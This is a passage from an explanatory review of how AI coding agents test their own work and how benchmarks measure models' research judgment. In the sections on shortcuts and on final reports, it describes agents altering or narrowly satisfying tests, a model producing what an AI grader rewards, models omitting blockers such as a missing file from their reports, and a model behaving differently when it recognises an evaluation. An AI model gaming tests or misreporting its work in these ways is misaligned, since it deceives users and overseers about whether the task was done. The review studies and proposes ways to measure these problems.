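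A test turns one such observation into a fixed pass-or-fail check. If the owner supplies a test that checks that a customer with an account but no purchases pays full price, the agent will discover its mistake the first time it runs the test. A test that the agent writes is based only on its own understanding of the job, so it can catch code that doesn't do what the agent intended, but not a misunderstanding of the job. Most projects also have older tests, which record what earlier developers wanted and fail if a change breaks a feature that used to work.

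Without a supplied test, a model stops when its work meets its own standard. Shumer found that Claude Opus 4.5 sometimes stopped at what "looks done" unless it was told exactly how its work would be checked. *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold* (Keverenge, 2026) reports that early testers of GPT-6.2 still complained of tasks that ended too soon, as well as unproductive loops. OpenAI believes that some testers missed last-minute improvements.

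### Can models act on perfect feedback?

When self-testing doesn't improve a result, the tests may have been poor, or the model may have responded badly to good ones. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) isolated the model's response by giving it feedback that was always correct and complete. They used short texts instead of code, because a program can check simple rules about a text without error. Some texts needed an exact number of words and had to keep certain phrases. Others needed particular words in set positions, such as the end of a sentence. The rest needed a set number of sentences and had to avoid certain words or keep each sentence within length limits.

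After each draft, the program listed every rule the text still broke. If the length was wrong, it gave the current word count, the target, the number of words to add or delete, and any missing required phrase. The model could revise up to eight times, and a run succeeded only if a single draft satisfied every rule. Nineteen models attempted 480 cases of each type.

Average success ranged from 17.4% for Qwen3 1.7B, a very small open model, to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5 reached 99.0%. Neither model size nor the quality of the first draft alone explained the differences. Llama 3.1 8B succeeded in 75.8% of cases, while Qwen3 32B, with four times as many parameters, succeeded in 56.0%. When Llama and GLM-4 9B both revised drafts that GLM had written, Llama reached the exact length in 85.4% of cases and GLM in 8.3%.

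The weaker models often made an edit of the wrong size, or none. One Qwen model typically left the word count unchanged after feedback to cut up to ten words or add up to twenty. In 79% to 90% of failed runs, depending on the type of rule, the model produced a draft identical to an earlier one. Jiang and colleagues deleted the earlier conversation from runs that had started repeating drafts. The share of Llama's runs that stopped repeating at the next step rose by 42 percentage points, but final success rose by only 11 points, to 21.7%.

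The strongest models, then, can act on exact feedback almost perfectly, at least in short texts with countable rules. Software is harder because a failed test shows that something is wrong but not how large the correction should be, and tests seldom cover every fault. Still, the near-perfect scores suggest that the value of self-testing in current models depends more on whether the test checks the right thing than on whether the models respond to it.

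### Switching the agent's own tests on and off

*Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct evidence on tests that agents write. It uses SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. According to the research group Epoch AI, the agent receives a description of the problem and the code as it stood before a human fixed it. When the agent finishes, a program runs tests that failed because of the bug and should now pass, and tests that passed before and should still pass.

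Models that wrote more tests did not solve more problems. Claude Opus 4.5 created new test files for 83.6% of the problems and solved 74.4%. GPT-5.2 created them for only 2.4% and solved 71.8%, while Kimi K2 Thinking created them for 97.6% and solved 63.4%. Agents also ran their own tests an average of 6.5 times on problems they failed to solve, compared with 4.8 times on problems they solved. This doesn't prove that testing is useless, because hard problems lead to both more testing and more failure. *Understanding Automated Program Repair Agents Through the Lens of Traceability* (2025) also found that success fell as difficulty rose, no matter how many tests an agent had written to reproduce the bug.

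To get around this, Chen and colleagues reran four models on the same 500 problems with different instructions. Two models that had left many problems without new tests were told to write some, and two that nearly always wrote tests were told not to. The table shows how often the agents changed their behaviour as instructed, and what happened to their results.

| Model | New instruction | Problems where the agent started or stopped writing tests as told | Solved before | Solved after | Change in tokens read |
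|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | Write tests | 93.2% | 359 | 359 | +9.0% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | Write tests | 36.8% | 371 | 366 | −3.7% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Write no tests | 68.0% | 317 | 304 | −49.0% |
| DeepSeek v3.2 Reasoner | Write no tests | 74.6% | 300 | 291 | −32.9% |

None of the four changes in problems solved is statistically significant. Without new tests, Kimi read half as many tokens and solved 13 fewer problems, but chance could easily produce that difference. The results are still compatible with a real loss of up to 6.4 percentage points for Kimi, so they don't show that the tests were useless. The agents could still run the project's existing tests and try out code on the command line, so the experiment measured only the value of writing new test files, which is one part of self-testing.

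DeepSeek's results weakly suggest that its tests did help. On the 373 problems where it stopped writing test files, it failed 49 that it had solved before and solved 28 that it had failed, a net loss of 21. Most of this loss doesn't show in its overall total because DeepSeek happened to do better on other problems, mainly ones where it wrote no tests in either run. A gap this large would be fairly unusual if the tests made no difference, but with four models and several ways to divide the problems, one such gap is not very surprising.

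The content of the tests may explain why they made so little difference. For each problem it solved with the help of a test file, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote about 20 statements that print a value and 5 that check one. A printed value gives the model new information, but the model still has to judge whether the value is right. For every model, over half of the checks required one exact result, which the model had to work out itself. If it made a mistake, a correct program would fail the test, and the agent might break the program while trying to fix it.

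Tests have a clearer benefit when they bring in outside information. In *Can Old Tests Do New Tricks for Resolving SWE Issues?* (2025), a tool selected the existing tests most relevant to each problem, replacing a larger set that included many irrelevant ones. Two agents that wrote their own tests to reproduce the bug solved 8.0% to 9.4% more problems with the selected tests. For Agentless, a system that follows a fixed repair procedure, the selected tests alone raised the success rate by 2.4% to 4.1%. Adding tests from a separate program that reproduces reported bugs brought the gain to between 9.4% and 12.9%. People who knew what the software was supposed to do had written the existing tests, which gave those tests a clear advantage over any the agent could write.

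### When the code and the test share a mistake

In the shop example, the agent might write a test that creates an account with no purchases, puts an item in the basket and checks for a 10% discount. The test would pass, because the agent wrote both the code and the test from the same misreading. Fifty more tests for different prices, currencies and browsers would all pass too.

An agent's tests can miss many more faults when they repeat the misreadings in its code. Suppose an agent writes 100 programs, 30 of them faulty, and repairs every fault that its tests reveal. If the tests are independent of the code and catch 80% of the faults, the agent repairs 24 programs and leaves 6 faulty. Now suppose that 15 of the 30 faults are misreadings that the tests repeat. The tests catch none of these and 80% of the other 15, which is 12, so 18 programs remain faulty, three times as many as with independent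 tests.

With *F* faulty programs, a share *s* of faults that the tests have in common with the code, and a catch rate *c* for the rest, the number left is

remaining faults = *F* × [*s* + (1 − *s*)(1 − *c*)]

Even perfect tests (*c* = 1) would leave *F* × *s*, or 15 faulty programs in the example. Raising the catch rate from 80% to 100% removes only 3 more faults, whereas the owner could clear up a misreading by saying in one sentence who counts as a returning customer. Asking about an ambiguous request may therefore improve the result more than writing many tests.

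Shared errors also make a pass less informative. Suppose the agent discards programs that fail instead of repairing them, and no correct program fails. With independent tests, 76 programs pass and 6 of these (8%) are faulty. With the shared misreadings, 88 pass and 18 (20%) are faulty. The test results look better in the second case because more programs pass, even though a larger share of those programs are faulty.

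Having a different model write the tests would help with errors peculiar to one model. It would help less when the request is ambiguous, because both models could easily misread it in the same way. The tests need to be based on information about the intended behaviour from a source such as the user, an existing set of tests or, when a program is being rewritten, the old version.

### Passing tests and acceptable code

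Even independent tests written by people leave out much of what makes a code change acceptable. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers from three SWE-bench Verified projects reviewed 296 AI-written changes without knowing whether a person or a model had written each one. These maintainers, who decide which changes enter their projects, would have rejected about half of the AI changes that passed the benchmark's tests.

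That figure already allows for disagreement among maintainers. METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had previously accepted, and the maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. After this adjustment, acceptance averaged 24 points below the automatic test score. With only 47 human changes, the 68% could be off by about 13 points in either direction, and METR's margins of error do not include this uncertainty.

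The maintainers rejected some changes for poor code quality, such as needless length or a failure to follow the project's conventions. These are partly matters of taste, and opinions vary so much that the maintainers also doubted changes their own projects had once accepted. But the tests had also missed plain faults, and the maintainers rejected changes that broke other parts of the program or did not solve the reported problem. The Decoder, a news site that covers AI, emphasised that many of the rejections were for functional faults like these.

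METR expects that better prompting could fix many of the problems, and it does not conclude that the models were incapable of writing acceptable code. Each model had one attempt, whereas a human developer normally gets comments from a maintainer and revises. The maintainers also worked without the automatic checks that their projects normally run. The newest model in the study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and most of its improvement over Claude Opus 4 was in code quality. The gap may well be smaller for today's models, but confirming that would take another round of blind reviews, because a higher test score would not be evidence of it.

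### Passing a test without doing the task

Training that rewards passing tests can encourage shortcuts, such as the altered tests that Ehrlich complained about. When the task is hard and the test is narrow, the agent may also write code that handles only the tested cases, or use a placeholder for a difficult part. With any of these shortcuts, the user still sees that the tests passed.

In both shared error and this kind of shortcut, the tests pass but the product is wrong. The remedies differ. A clearer request helps an agent that has misunderstood the task but does little about one that takes shortcuts. Shortcuts call for some tests that the agent cannot edit and others that it cannot see. Comparing pass rates on the visible and hidden tests also measures the problem. If an agent passes 95% of the visible tests and 70% of equally difficult hidden ones, much of its apparent success is specific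 to the tests it could see.

Agents can also take shortcuts when a model, rather than a test, grades their work. *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra seems very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, which may differ from what the user intended. This is a commentator's impression, not a measurement, but it is what one would expect if training rewarded the grader's approval.

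### Does the agent report what went wrong?

Someone who leaves an agent to work alone for hours will rely on its final report. Suppose the shop's agent needs a file of past purchases and cannot find it. It invents a few customers, tests the discount on them and reports that everything works. Every test did pass, but the owner doesn't learn that the feature has never run on real data. If the agent had mentioned the missing file, the owner could have supplied it in a minute.

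OpenAI tests its models for this kind of omission. In September 2026, it reported that GPT-6 Astra deceived users much less than its predecessor, but cautioned that the measure covers only one aspect of honesty. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists two tests of honesty towards users, one about coding and one in which a search tool is broken.

According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, published in November, the two new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests, but in two tests they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this problem in a section titled "Blocker Deception". OpenAI added instructions to Codex, its coding agent, that substantially reduce the omissions. The models can evidently report obstacles when instructed to, so developers who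 use them outside Codex need to include similar instructions.

The word "deception" may suggest more intent than the tests can establish. A model might leave out an obstacle because its training favoured short, positive summaries, though the result for the user is the same. Mowshowitz (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, doubts even the reassuring part of the results. The system card also reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing that it was being evaluated. A model that recognises a test may report more honestly there than in ordinary work, so equal scores from a model that recognises tests more often could hide a decline in its honesty in ordinary work.

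### Measuring the value of self-testing

To measure how good a set of tests is, a tester makes many copies of a working program and plants one small error in each, such as "more than" in place of "at least". The mutation score is the share of faulty copies that fail at least one test. The tester must also run the tests on the original program, because a test that rejects every program would catch every planted error.

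The mutation score detects weaknesses in tests that simpler measures miss. *Multi-Agent LLM Collaboration for Unit Test Generation via Human-Testing-Inspired Workflows* (2026) used it to evaluate TestAgent, a system in which one agent writes tests and another reviews them. Without the reviewer, the mutation score fell by 8.1%, while line coverage, the share of the program's lines that the tests run, fell by only 4.5%. A test can run a line of code without checking what the line produced, so weak tests can still have high coverage.

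However, testing with planted faults treats the original program as correct, so it doesn't detect mistakes already in the program. The shop agent's tests could catch every small change to its discount code and earn a perfect mutation score even if the code gives the discount to the wrong people. In the formula above, the method estimates *c* but not *s*.

Hidden tests can reveal errors shared by an agent's code and its own tests, if the person who writes the hidden tests knows what the user wanted and has not seen the code. Someone can then read through the faults that only the hidden tests caught and count how many come from a shared misreading of the task. Hidden tests also show whether the agent knows when to stop. If it declares 80 of 100 tasks finished, and 72 of those pass but only 4 of the other 20 do, its decision to stop helps predict whether the work is correct. It would not help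 if the pass rate were the same in both groups.

A tester can check agents' reports the same way, by planting an obstacle, such as a deleted file or a tool that returns nothing, and counting how often the final report mentions it. Some runs should have no obstacle, so that an agent can't score well by reporting one every time.

None of this shows how much self-testing improves the finished work. Measuring that requires running the same agent with and without self-testing, on the same tasks and with the same amount of computing, as in the comparisons of revision with voting. It also requires many runs. In the experiment by Chen and colleagues, GPT-5.2 solved 359 problems under each instruction, but 27 of those were solved only under the first and a different 27 only under the second. With that much variation, a comparison on 500 problems has a margin of error of about 2.8 percentage points.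 Reducing the margin to one point would take roughly 4,000 pairs of runs.

A more informative experiment would add one source of information at a time. The agent would first work without running anything, then with permission to run its code, then with the project's existing tests, then with tests of its own, and finally with tests from the user. Each step would show how much that source improves the results and how much more computing it takes. If the agent's own tests added little on some type of task, as they did for GPT-5.2, it might be better to use the computing for a second attempt, or to ask the user a question.

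## Do models agree with experts about which ideas are better?

A research proposal can't be checked with hidden tests the way a program can, so somebody has to decide whether the project deserves months of work before anyone knows how it will turn out. *TASTE* (The AI Safety Taste Evaluation), a benchmark Anthropic published in August 2026, compared models' choices between pairs of proposals with those of experienced researchers (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026). The proposals were for AI safety research, which tries to prevent harm from AI systems.

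### How researchers' opinions became 92 test pairs

Baig and colleagues started from 93 proposals that researchers had written for a four-month fellowship at Anthropic. Claude Opus 4.6 read each one and inferred a question that might have prompted it, such as why a defence does well on benchmarks but fails against new attacks. The team added some questions of its own. Opus then wrote 80 short proposals per question, and several rounds of mostly automatic selection cut these to three per question, leaving 135 proposals for 45 questions. The selection favoured proposals that resembled the human ones, which the team thought raised their quality but made them less original.

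In December 2025 the team entered two AI-generated proposals, produced with an earlier setup, in a real selection round without telling the selectors, and nobody noticed that they were AI-generated. Out of 74 proposals, one ranked 37th and the other last.

Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience rated the 135 proposals, with four researchers assigned to each question. They gave each proposal an overall score from 1 (typical language model output) to 5 (the work of a full-time safety researcher) and rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. After working alone, they discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores. Each question had two pairs, so Baig and colleagues could compare one pair's opinions with the other's.

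The benchmark keeps a comparison only if one researcher was strongly confident about both proposals after the discussion and scored them at least two points apart. That researcher's preference becomes the correct answer. Among the strongly confident comparisons, 979 had a gap of at least one point and 166 had a gap of at least two. One proposal appeared in 40 of those 166, so Baig and colleagues limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 comparisons. One researcher supplied the answers for 38 of the 92.

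To estimate how well another researcher would do, the team checked which proposal the other discussion pair's scores favoured. It was the "correct" one 77% of the time. In 74 of the 92 pairs of proposals, the two proposals answer different questions, and often no single outsider had rated both. The estimate then compares scores from different people, which probably lowers the figure because people use a five-point scale differently. On the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals, agreement was 83%.

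### Is 60% better than guessing?

Baig and colleagues tested nineteen models, the newest from July 2026. Claude Fable 5 scored highest, at 60%, followed by Kimi K3 at 59% and Grok 4.5 at 58%. Claude Opus 5 scored 51% and GPT-5.6 Sol 48%, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of agents. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored lowest, at 41%.

A score on 92 pairs depends partly on luck. If a model would pick the expert's choice 60% of the time in the long run, the standard error of its score on *n* = 92 pairs is

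√(0.6 × 0.4 / 92) = 0.051, or 5.1 percentage points

The 95% interval for Fable 5's long-run rate (1.96 standard errors in each direction) runs from about 50% to 70%. The true interval is wider because some pairs share a proposal. A model that misjudges a proposal appearing in ten pairs can get all ten wrong.

How many pairs would be enough? Suppose a tester wants an 80% chance of detecting that a model with a true rate of 60% is not guessing, and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm. The required number is

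*n* = (1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5) + 0.84 × √(0.6 × 0.4))² / (0.6 − 0.5)² ≈ 194

A tester would need roughly 1,500 pairs to distinguish a model that agrees with experts 65% of the time from one that agrees 60% of the time, assuming the two models' mistakes are unrelated. That is about twice the size of TASTE.

Fable 5's score was also the highest of nineteen, and the highest of many scores is likely to be a lucky one. If nineteen models guessed independently on 92 pairs, the best would score nearly 60% on average and the worst about 40%. The actual best and worst scores were 60% and 41%. The standard deviation of the scores was 5.1 points, compared with the 5.2 expected from guessing. The ranking of models on TASTE therefore carries very little information.

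Further results together make it likely that Fable 5 does somewhat better than chance, although they reuse many of the same pairs and so are not independent. Its score rose from 48% at the lowest reasoning effort to 60% at the highest, and it rose by the same amount when the model scored proposals one at a time. It also reached 62% on the 52 pairs that exclude the four most common proposals, where the researchers' agreement was about 70%. The evidence that models fall short of the researchers is stronger, since even Fable 5 trails them by 17 points, with a margin of error of about 13.

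### Where the models went wrong

The average combines two kinds of pairs with very different results. The table shows how Fable 5 did on each kind, with and without seeing the questions that the proposals answered.

| Pairs | Number | Researchers' agreement | Fable 5, question shown | Fable 5, question hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposals from different questions | 74 | 76% | 69% | 61% |
| Proposals from the same question | 18 | 82% | 31% | 47% |

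The instructions told both the researchers and the models to judge the ideas themselves, not how well they answered the question, but the models often ignored this instruction. When two proposals answered the same question, 42% of the models' written justifications relied mainly on which one answered it better, compared with 5% for pairs from different questions. Hiding the question raised five leading models' scores on the same-question pairs by an average of 17 points. That is a gain of only three pairs out of 18, but it is consistent with the justifications. Developers train models to answer the question they are given, which may make them worse at recognizing the better idea when it departs from the question.

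Baig and colleagues take Fable 5's 69% on pairs from different questions as a sign that future models could close the gap with researchers. They may be right, but 69% is the highest of the four figures in the table, has a margin of error of about 11 points, and falls to 61% when the question is hidden.

Models also gave the wrong weight to qualities they could recognise. Baig and colleagues separately asked five models which proposal in each pair was more novel, and the answers correlated with the researchers' preferences at 0.36 to 0.51. The same answers hardly correlated with the models' own preferences, which mostly followed their ratings of importance. Those ratings had little relation to the researchers' preferences. A model could therefore have improved its score by giving more weight to novelty.

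Scores also depended on how the question was asked. In the main setup, a model had to predict the preference of one particular researcher, identified only by a code. Opus 5 scored 51% at this, but 62% when asked for its own opinion. It scored 35% when given examples of researchers' past ratings but not the rating instructions. Models given examples often relied on crude rules, such as checking which techniques a researcher seemed to like, which is closer to profiling the rater than to judging the research.

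### What agreement implies about accuracy

Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that two judges each identify it with probability *p*, independently of each other. They agree when both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Solving for *p* gives

*p* = (1 + √(2 × agreement − 1)) / 2

The researchers agreed on 53% of pairs before discussion, counting judgments at every level of confidence. This implies that each was right about 62% of the time, even though 53% is close to the agreement expected from guessing. Agreement of 77% implies accuracy of about 87%. Agreement is always lower than accuracy in this range because a mistake by either judge can make them disagree.

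If the official answers are right 87% of the time, a model with perfect judgment would score only 87% on TASTE. A model that scored 77% would be as good as another researcher, and a reliably higher score would suggest that it was better. A model that is right with probability *m* agrees with the official answers at a rate of 0.87*m* + 0.13(1 − *m*), so Fable 5's score of 60% corresponds to an accuracy of about 64%.

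One of the two assumptions behind these figures is that both judges are equally good. In TASTE, the official answers come from researchers who were strongly confident, while the checkers could have any level of confidence. If the official answers were right 95% of the time, the checkers would need to be right only 80% of the time to produce 77% agreement.

The more serious assumption is that the judges make their mistakes independently. Two researchers who both overrate a fashionable technique will agree about it and both be wrong. The ten raters came from a fellowship and a research centre in the same small field, so some of their agreement probably reflects shared habits of thought. Expert agreement can show that a preference isn't peculiar to one person, but not that the preferred project would produce more useful results. Scoring predictions against the outcomes of finished projects avoids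 this problem, but someone has to carry out the projects first.

### What about the cases where experts disagree?

Choosing between a good proposal and a poor one takes less judgment than choosing between two good ones. TASTE leaves out most close calls, because its rules discard about five in six of the strongly confident comparisons when the gap is less than two points. A research manager who can fund only one of two strong projects might learn little from a model's score on the remaining pairs.

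Without agreement among experts, there is nothing to score a model against, and when agreement is weak, even a perfect model would score low. If researchers agree only 53% of the time, a model as good as they are would also score 53%, and a perfect model would score 62%. Distinguishing 53% from guessing would take about 2,200 pairs of ideas. Using more raters per pair would help. If fifteen raters were each right 62% of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right about 83% of the time. But a majority vote improves accuracy only where there is a right answer that some raters have missed.

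To find out why researchers disagreed, Baig and colleagues recorded the discussions and had a model classify 129 disagreements. In 17%, one researcher had misread the proposal. In 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work, and another 11% came from confusing text or from doubt about how well a proposal answered its question. Discussion or more raters can remove errors like these. In 23% of cases, the researchers had different expectations about facts, such as whether a technique would work in new settings. These cases have a right answer, but finding it might require doing the project. In a further 21%, the researchers weighted importance, feasibility and novelty differently. There may be no right answer in these cases, and a tester can only state the weights and check whether the model applies them consistently.

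The objection is therefore strongest when experts disagree about facts, because those questions have right answers that a vote among experts can miss. It is weaker when the disagreement comes from carelessness, since leaving those cases out loses nothing of interest.

Discussion did not increase the researchers' agreement overall, which went from 53% before discussion to 49% after it. Agreement rose only among strongly confident judgments, from 59% to 68%, and fell among the others. This may be because people lowered their stated confidence after hearing a good counterargument, so a "strong" rating was a more reliable sign of confidence afterwards. The 68% comes from just 58 comparisons and has a margin of error of about 12 points. Averaging the scores of two discussion partners without any discussion produced 57%, which suggests that the conversation itself added something, but the samples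 are too small to be sure.

### Judging whether an idea is new

Developers of systems that generate research ideas often use a model grader, a language model that scores another model's work, to decide which ideas are original. In *Old Ideas, Novel Problems*, Sternlicht, Shahid and colleagues (2026) tested how reliable these graders are, using papers submitted to ICLR, a leading machine learning conference that makes its reviews public.

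Opus 4.6 searched the reviews for sentences that affirmed or disputed a paper's originality. The team then picked 154 accepted papers from the top tenth of their areas, whose originality most reviewers had praised and none had disputed. It also picked 145 rejected papers from the bottom tenth, whose originality most reviewers had disputed and none had praised. The graders saw only abstracts, without results that would reveal how well the work had turned out. In another version of the test, 154 ideas from Claude Sonnet 4.5 replaced the rejected papers. Sonnet had received only the name of a research area and had made a single attempt, so the team assumed that its ideas were less novel than the best human ones. A computer science professor who didn't know the source of each idea preferred the human one in all 30 pairs checked, including 25 that Opus 4.6 had got wrong.

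Six models judged each pair six times, three times in each order. When both ideas came from human papers, the models picked the more original one in 80% to 87% of cases, counting a tie as half. These scores are far higher than those on TASTE, probably in large part because the pairs were easier to judge. The ICLR papers came from opposite ends of the ratings, and several reviewers had agreed about each one. The TASTE proposals were all written by a single model, and an automatic selection had already removed many weak ones. Models can evidently agree with experts about originality when the ideas differ enough in originality.

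When the comparison included generated ideas, the range widened to between 57% and 88%, and scores began to depend heavily on the wording of the prompt. One prompt told the grader that conference reviewers had judged one of the two ideas novel and the other not, and asked which was which. Another asked only which idea was novel, without mentioning reviewers. GPT-5.4 scored 95% with the first prompt and 46% with the second, again counting ties as half. The difference was 52.6 points when ties counted as failures.

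This result would hold even if the experts' labels were wrong. If a grader's accuracy differs by 52.6 percentage points between two prompts, its verdicts must differ on at least 52.6% of the pairs, and here they differed on 55.8%. Two different verdicts on the same pair can't both be right, whatever the correct answer is. A grader with a settled view of which idea was newer would have given nearly the same answers to both prompts.

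The better prompt mentions conference reviewers, which may also have led models to pick out the real conference paper instead of the more original idea. Compared with the standard prompt, it raised all six models' scores by 7 to 23 points on pairs with a generated idea, and Opus 4.6 got every one of these pairs right. On pairs of human papers, it changed no score by more than 1.3 points. Differences in writing style don't fully explain this pattern, because Sternlicht and colleagues still found it after rewriting all the ideas in a common format. But the content of an idea could also reveal that a model wrote it.

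The usual remedies did not fix the problem. When graders received five abstracts of related work, some improved by up to 16 points and others didn't improve at all. One grader correctly judged a combination of two concepts to be novel, but after reading separate papers on each, it dismissed the idea as a direct combination of existing concepts. More reasoning seldom helped much. A GPT-5.6 Sol grader with unlimited literature search cost ten times as much as Opus 4.6 with standard retrieval and scored 11 points lower. Two systems that other researchers had built to judge novelty did worse than the cheapest ordinary prompt.

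This instability can change which of two idea generators looks better. Sternlicht and colleagues compared ideas from stronger and weaker models of the same family. Changing the prompt reversed a quarter to a third of the verdicts on average and moved the stronger model's share of wins by up to 29 percentage points. A developer who reports that a new system produces more original ideas should therefore show that the result holds across several reasonable prompts and more than one grader. Checking the grader on human papers isn't enough, because GPT-5.4 looked steadier than Opus 4.6 on those papers but much less steady on generated ideas.

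### Rating arguments instead of conclusions

Philosophers have disagreed for centuries about questions such as whether people have free will, but those who disagree about a conclusion can often agree that a particular argument for it is bad. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2025) introduces a benchmark based on this observation, called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation (LMCA), which the nonprofit Redwood Research maintains. Each item pairs a text defending a position with an objection to it. Experts rate the objection from 0 to 1 overall and on six further scales, including how central the point it attacks is to the position, how well it succeeds and whether its claims are correct. A model rates the same objections, and its score depends on how closely its ratings match the experts'.

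One item concerns the view that facts alone can never establish what anyone ought to do. The position text presents an argument that is meant to refute this view: Aunt Dahlia believes that Bertie ought to marry Madeline, all her beliefs are true, and so Bertie ought to marry Madeline. One objection is that the first premise already contains an "ought". The three experts who rated it gave it between 0 and 0.05, because the premise only states a fact about what Aunt Dahlia believes. A better objection is that the second premise implicitly contains the "ought", since it implies that people ought to do whatever she thinks they ought to do. This objection received 0.95 to 1. Claude Opus 4 gave the first objection 0.9 and praised its precision. The error is typical of models of that time, which often reached a verdict without working through the argument.

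The 2025 paper also tested whether experts can agree on such ratings. Four to six people independently rated up to 52 objections, then discussed them in meetings for seven to eight hours. They were told to change a rating only for a reason, never just because others disagreed. Their first ratings were 0.08 to 0.13 away from the final group average, on a measure that combines the scales, and their final ratings were 0.06 to 0.07 away. GPT-5, the best model at the time, was 0.17 away. The comparison slightly favors the humans, since each person's final rating was part of the average. Only three large disagreements remained, one of them about how convincing a thought experiment was. On at least one objection, raters with opposite views of the conclusion came to agree closely about the strength of the argument, as the method requires.

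Discussion seems to have worked better here than in TASTE. The raters spent much longer on fewer items. A written argument also contains most of what a reader needs to assess it, whereas the value of a research proposal depends on how experiments turn out. The raters were also close collaborators, which may have made agreement easier.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) reports that LMCA had grown to 560 positions and 1,461 objections by August 2026. Emery Cooper, one of the benchmark's creators, rated all but 16 of the objections, and most have no second rating. A high score therefore mainly means that a model judges arguments as Cooper does. The validation exercise provides some evidence that other experts in the group would mostly agree with Cooper's ratings, but philosophers with different training might not.

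Models might also score well without following the arguments. The 2025 paper warns that objections written by models were disproportionately weak, while long ones that the team wrote in its own style were almost always strong. A model could therefore predict many of the ratings just by recognising who wrote each objection. A tester could check for this by rewriting all the objections in one style and seeing whether models' scores fall, much as Sternlicht and colleagues did with research ideas.

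The results also depend on the scoring method. In 2025, only a few leading models had a smaller squared error than a program that gave every objection the average rating, a little over 0.3. Most of them could still tell better objections from worse ones, but their ratings were too high or too extreme. Epoch AI explains that the current LMCA score doesn't penalize this because it is the correlation between the model's overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. A model that rates everything 0.2 too high loses no points as long as its ratings rise and fall with the experts'. Because the experts' ratings contain noise, even an ideal judge would score only about 85.

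Scores on LMCA have risen steadily. The 2025 ranking measured how often and how badly a model put two objections in the wrong order. Random ratings had an error of 0.173, GPT-4o 0.146 and GPT-5 0.080. Reasoning before answering made little difference then. In August 2026, Claude Opus 5 had the highest score, 73.6, on an index that combines LMCA with two other benchmarks and has an estimated ceiling of 91. LMCA makes up 60% of the index, so Opus 5 must have scored at least 56 on LMCA, even if it got full marks on the other two benchmarks. Cooper and colleagues report that the best models are still well below 85.

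Cooper and colleagues loosely expect LMCA to start saturating around August 2027. Todd (2026), in *"Unverifiable" tasks won't stop AI progress*, extends the trend since 2023 and projects parity with human experts in the first half of 2028. Both forecasts assume that a roughly linear trend will continue, which is a fair guess for a year or two, but still only a guess. Todd also reports similar progress on another Redwood test, in which models comment on research notes about AI alignment.

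The rise in LMCA scores is better evidence of progress in judgment than anything in TASTE, because the LMCA dataset is much larger and shows a consistent difference between older and newer models. But LMCA tests a narrower skill than agents need at work, because an argument is complete on the page, whereas an agent also has to notice what needs deciding. Cooper and colleagues cite METR's Frontier Risk Report from early 2026, which found that agents had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human experts" but were exceptionally strong on problems where progress is easy to verify.

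Expert ratings could also be used to train models. *Training a Conceptual Reasoning Judge* examines whether the LMCA ratings can improve models' reasoning as well as measure it. A model trained on them might learn only what Cooper tends to like. Testers could check for this by having experts from outside the group rate new arguments on unfamiliar topics.

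## Can models design and interpret experiments as well as experts?

Anthropic's TASTE benchmark scores models by their agreement with experts. When a research problem has a measurable goal, testers can instead let a model choose the experiments, have them run, and measure how good the outcome is. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), a benchmark developed at P-Zero Research, tested 20 models and 24 human experts this way. It measures experimental taste, the part of research taste that involves designing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them once the problem is fixed.

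### Separating ideas from code

A researcher who also writes the code can fail because of a bad idea or a bug. TasteVal therefore divides the work between two agents. The model under test, called the Researcher, decides which experiments to run and what to conclude from them, but can't run them itself. It sends a description of each experiment to the Coder, an agent that uses Claude Opus 4.8 to write the code, run it and report the results. Human experts direct the same Coder, which isn't told whether a person or a model wrote the description.

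This separation would fail if the Coder improved weak ideas. Its instructions forbid it to fill important gaps in a description or suggest what to try next, and two other models enforce the rules. One rejects descriptions that dictate details of the code or are so vague that the Coder would have to make research decisions. The other sends back reports that contain advice, interpretation or scores on hidden data.

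TasteVal has eight tasks in AI research, including selecting training data, training language models and making models resist prompts designed to defeat their safeguards. Jaffe and Sherburn keep the tasks secret so that no model can learn the solutions in training, but they published one they had decided not to use. In that task, the Researcher has about 5 billion tokens of raw web text in nine languages and must choose 500 million to train a small language model on. The model is scored on how well it predicts unseen text in the nine languages, which all count equally, although the pool holds 1.47 billion tokens of Chinese and only 12 million of Zulu.

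The published example starts by giving each language an equal share of 55.5 million tokens, which means using all the Zulu text more than four times. Repeating it less, or filtering out menus and spam first, might be better. The Researcher can reason about such choices, but it can only find out which works better by using part of its budget.

That budget is 40 hours of computing on one H100, a powerful chip for training AI models, within 120 hours of ordinary time. Thinking doesn't count toward the 40 hours. After each scored experiment, the Researcher sees the result on a validation set, which is data reserved for checking progress. The final score comes from a separate test set that the Researcher never sees.

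### The experts

The 24 experts had research experience directly related to their tasks and had recently worked at organisations such as OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the University of Oxford. Before starting, each spent 4 to 16 paid hours reading the relevant literature. They could not use AI to design experiments or interpret the results.

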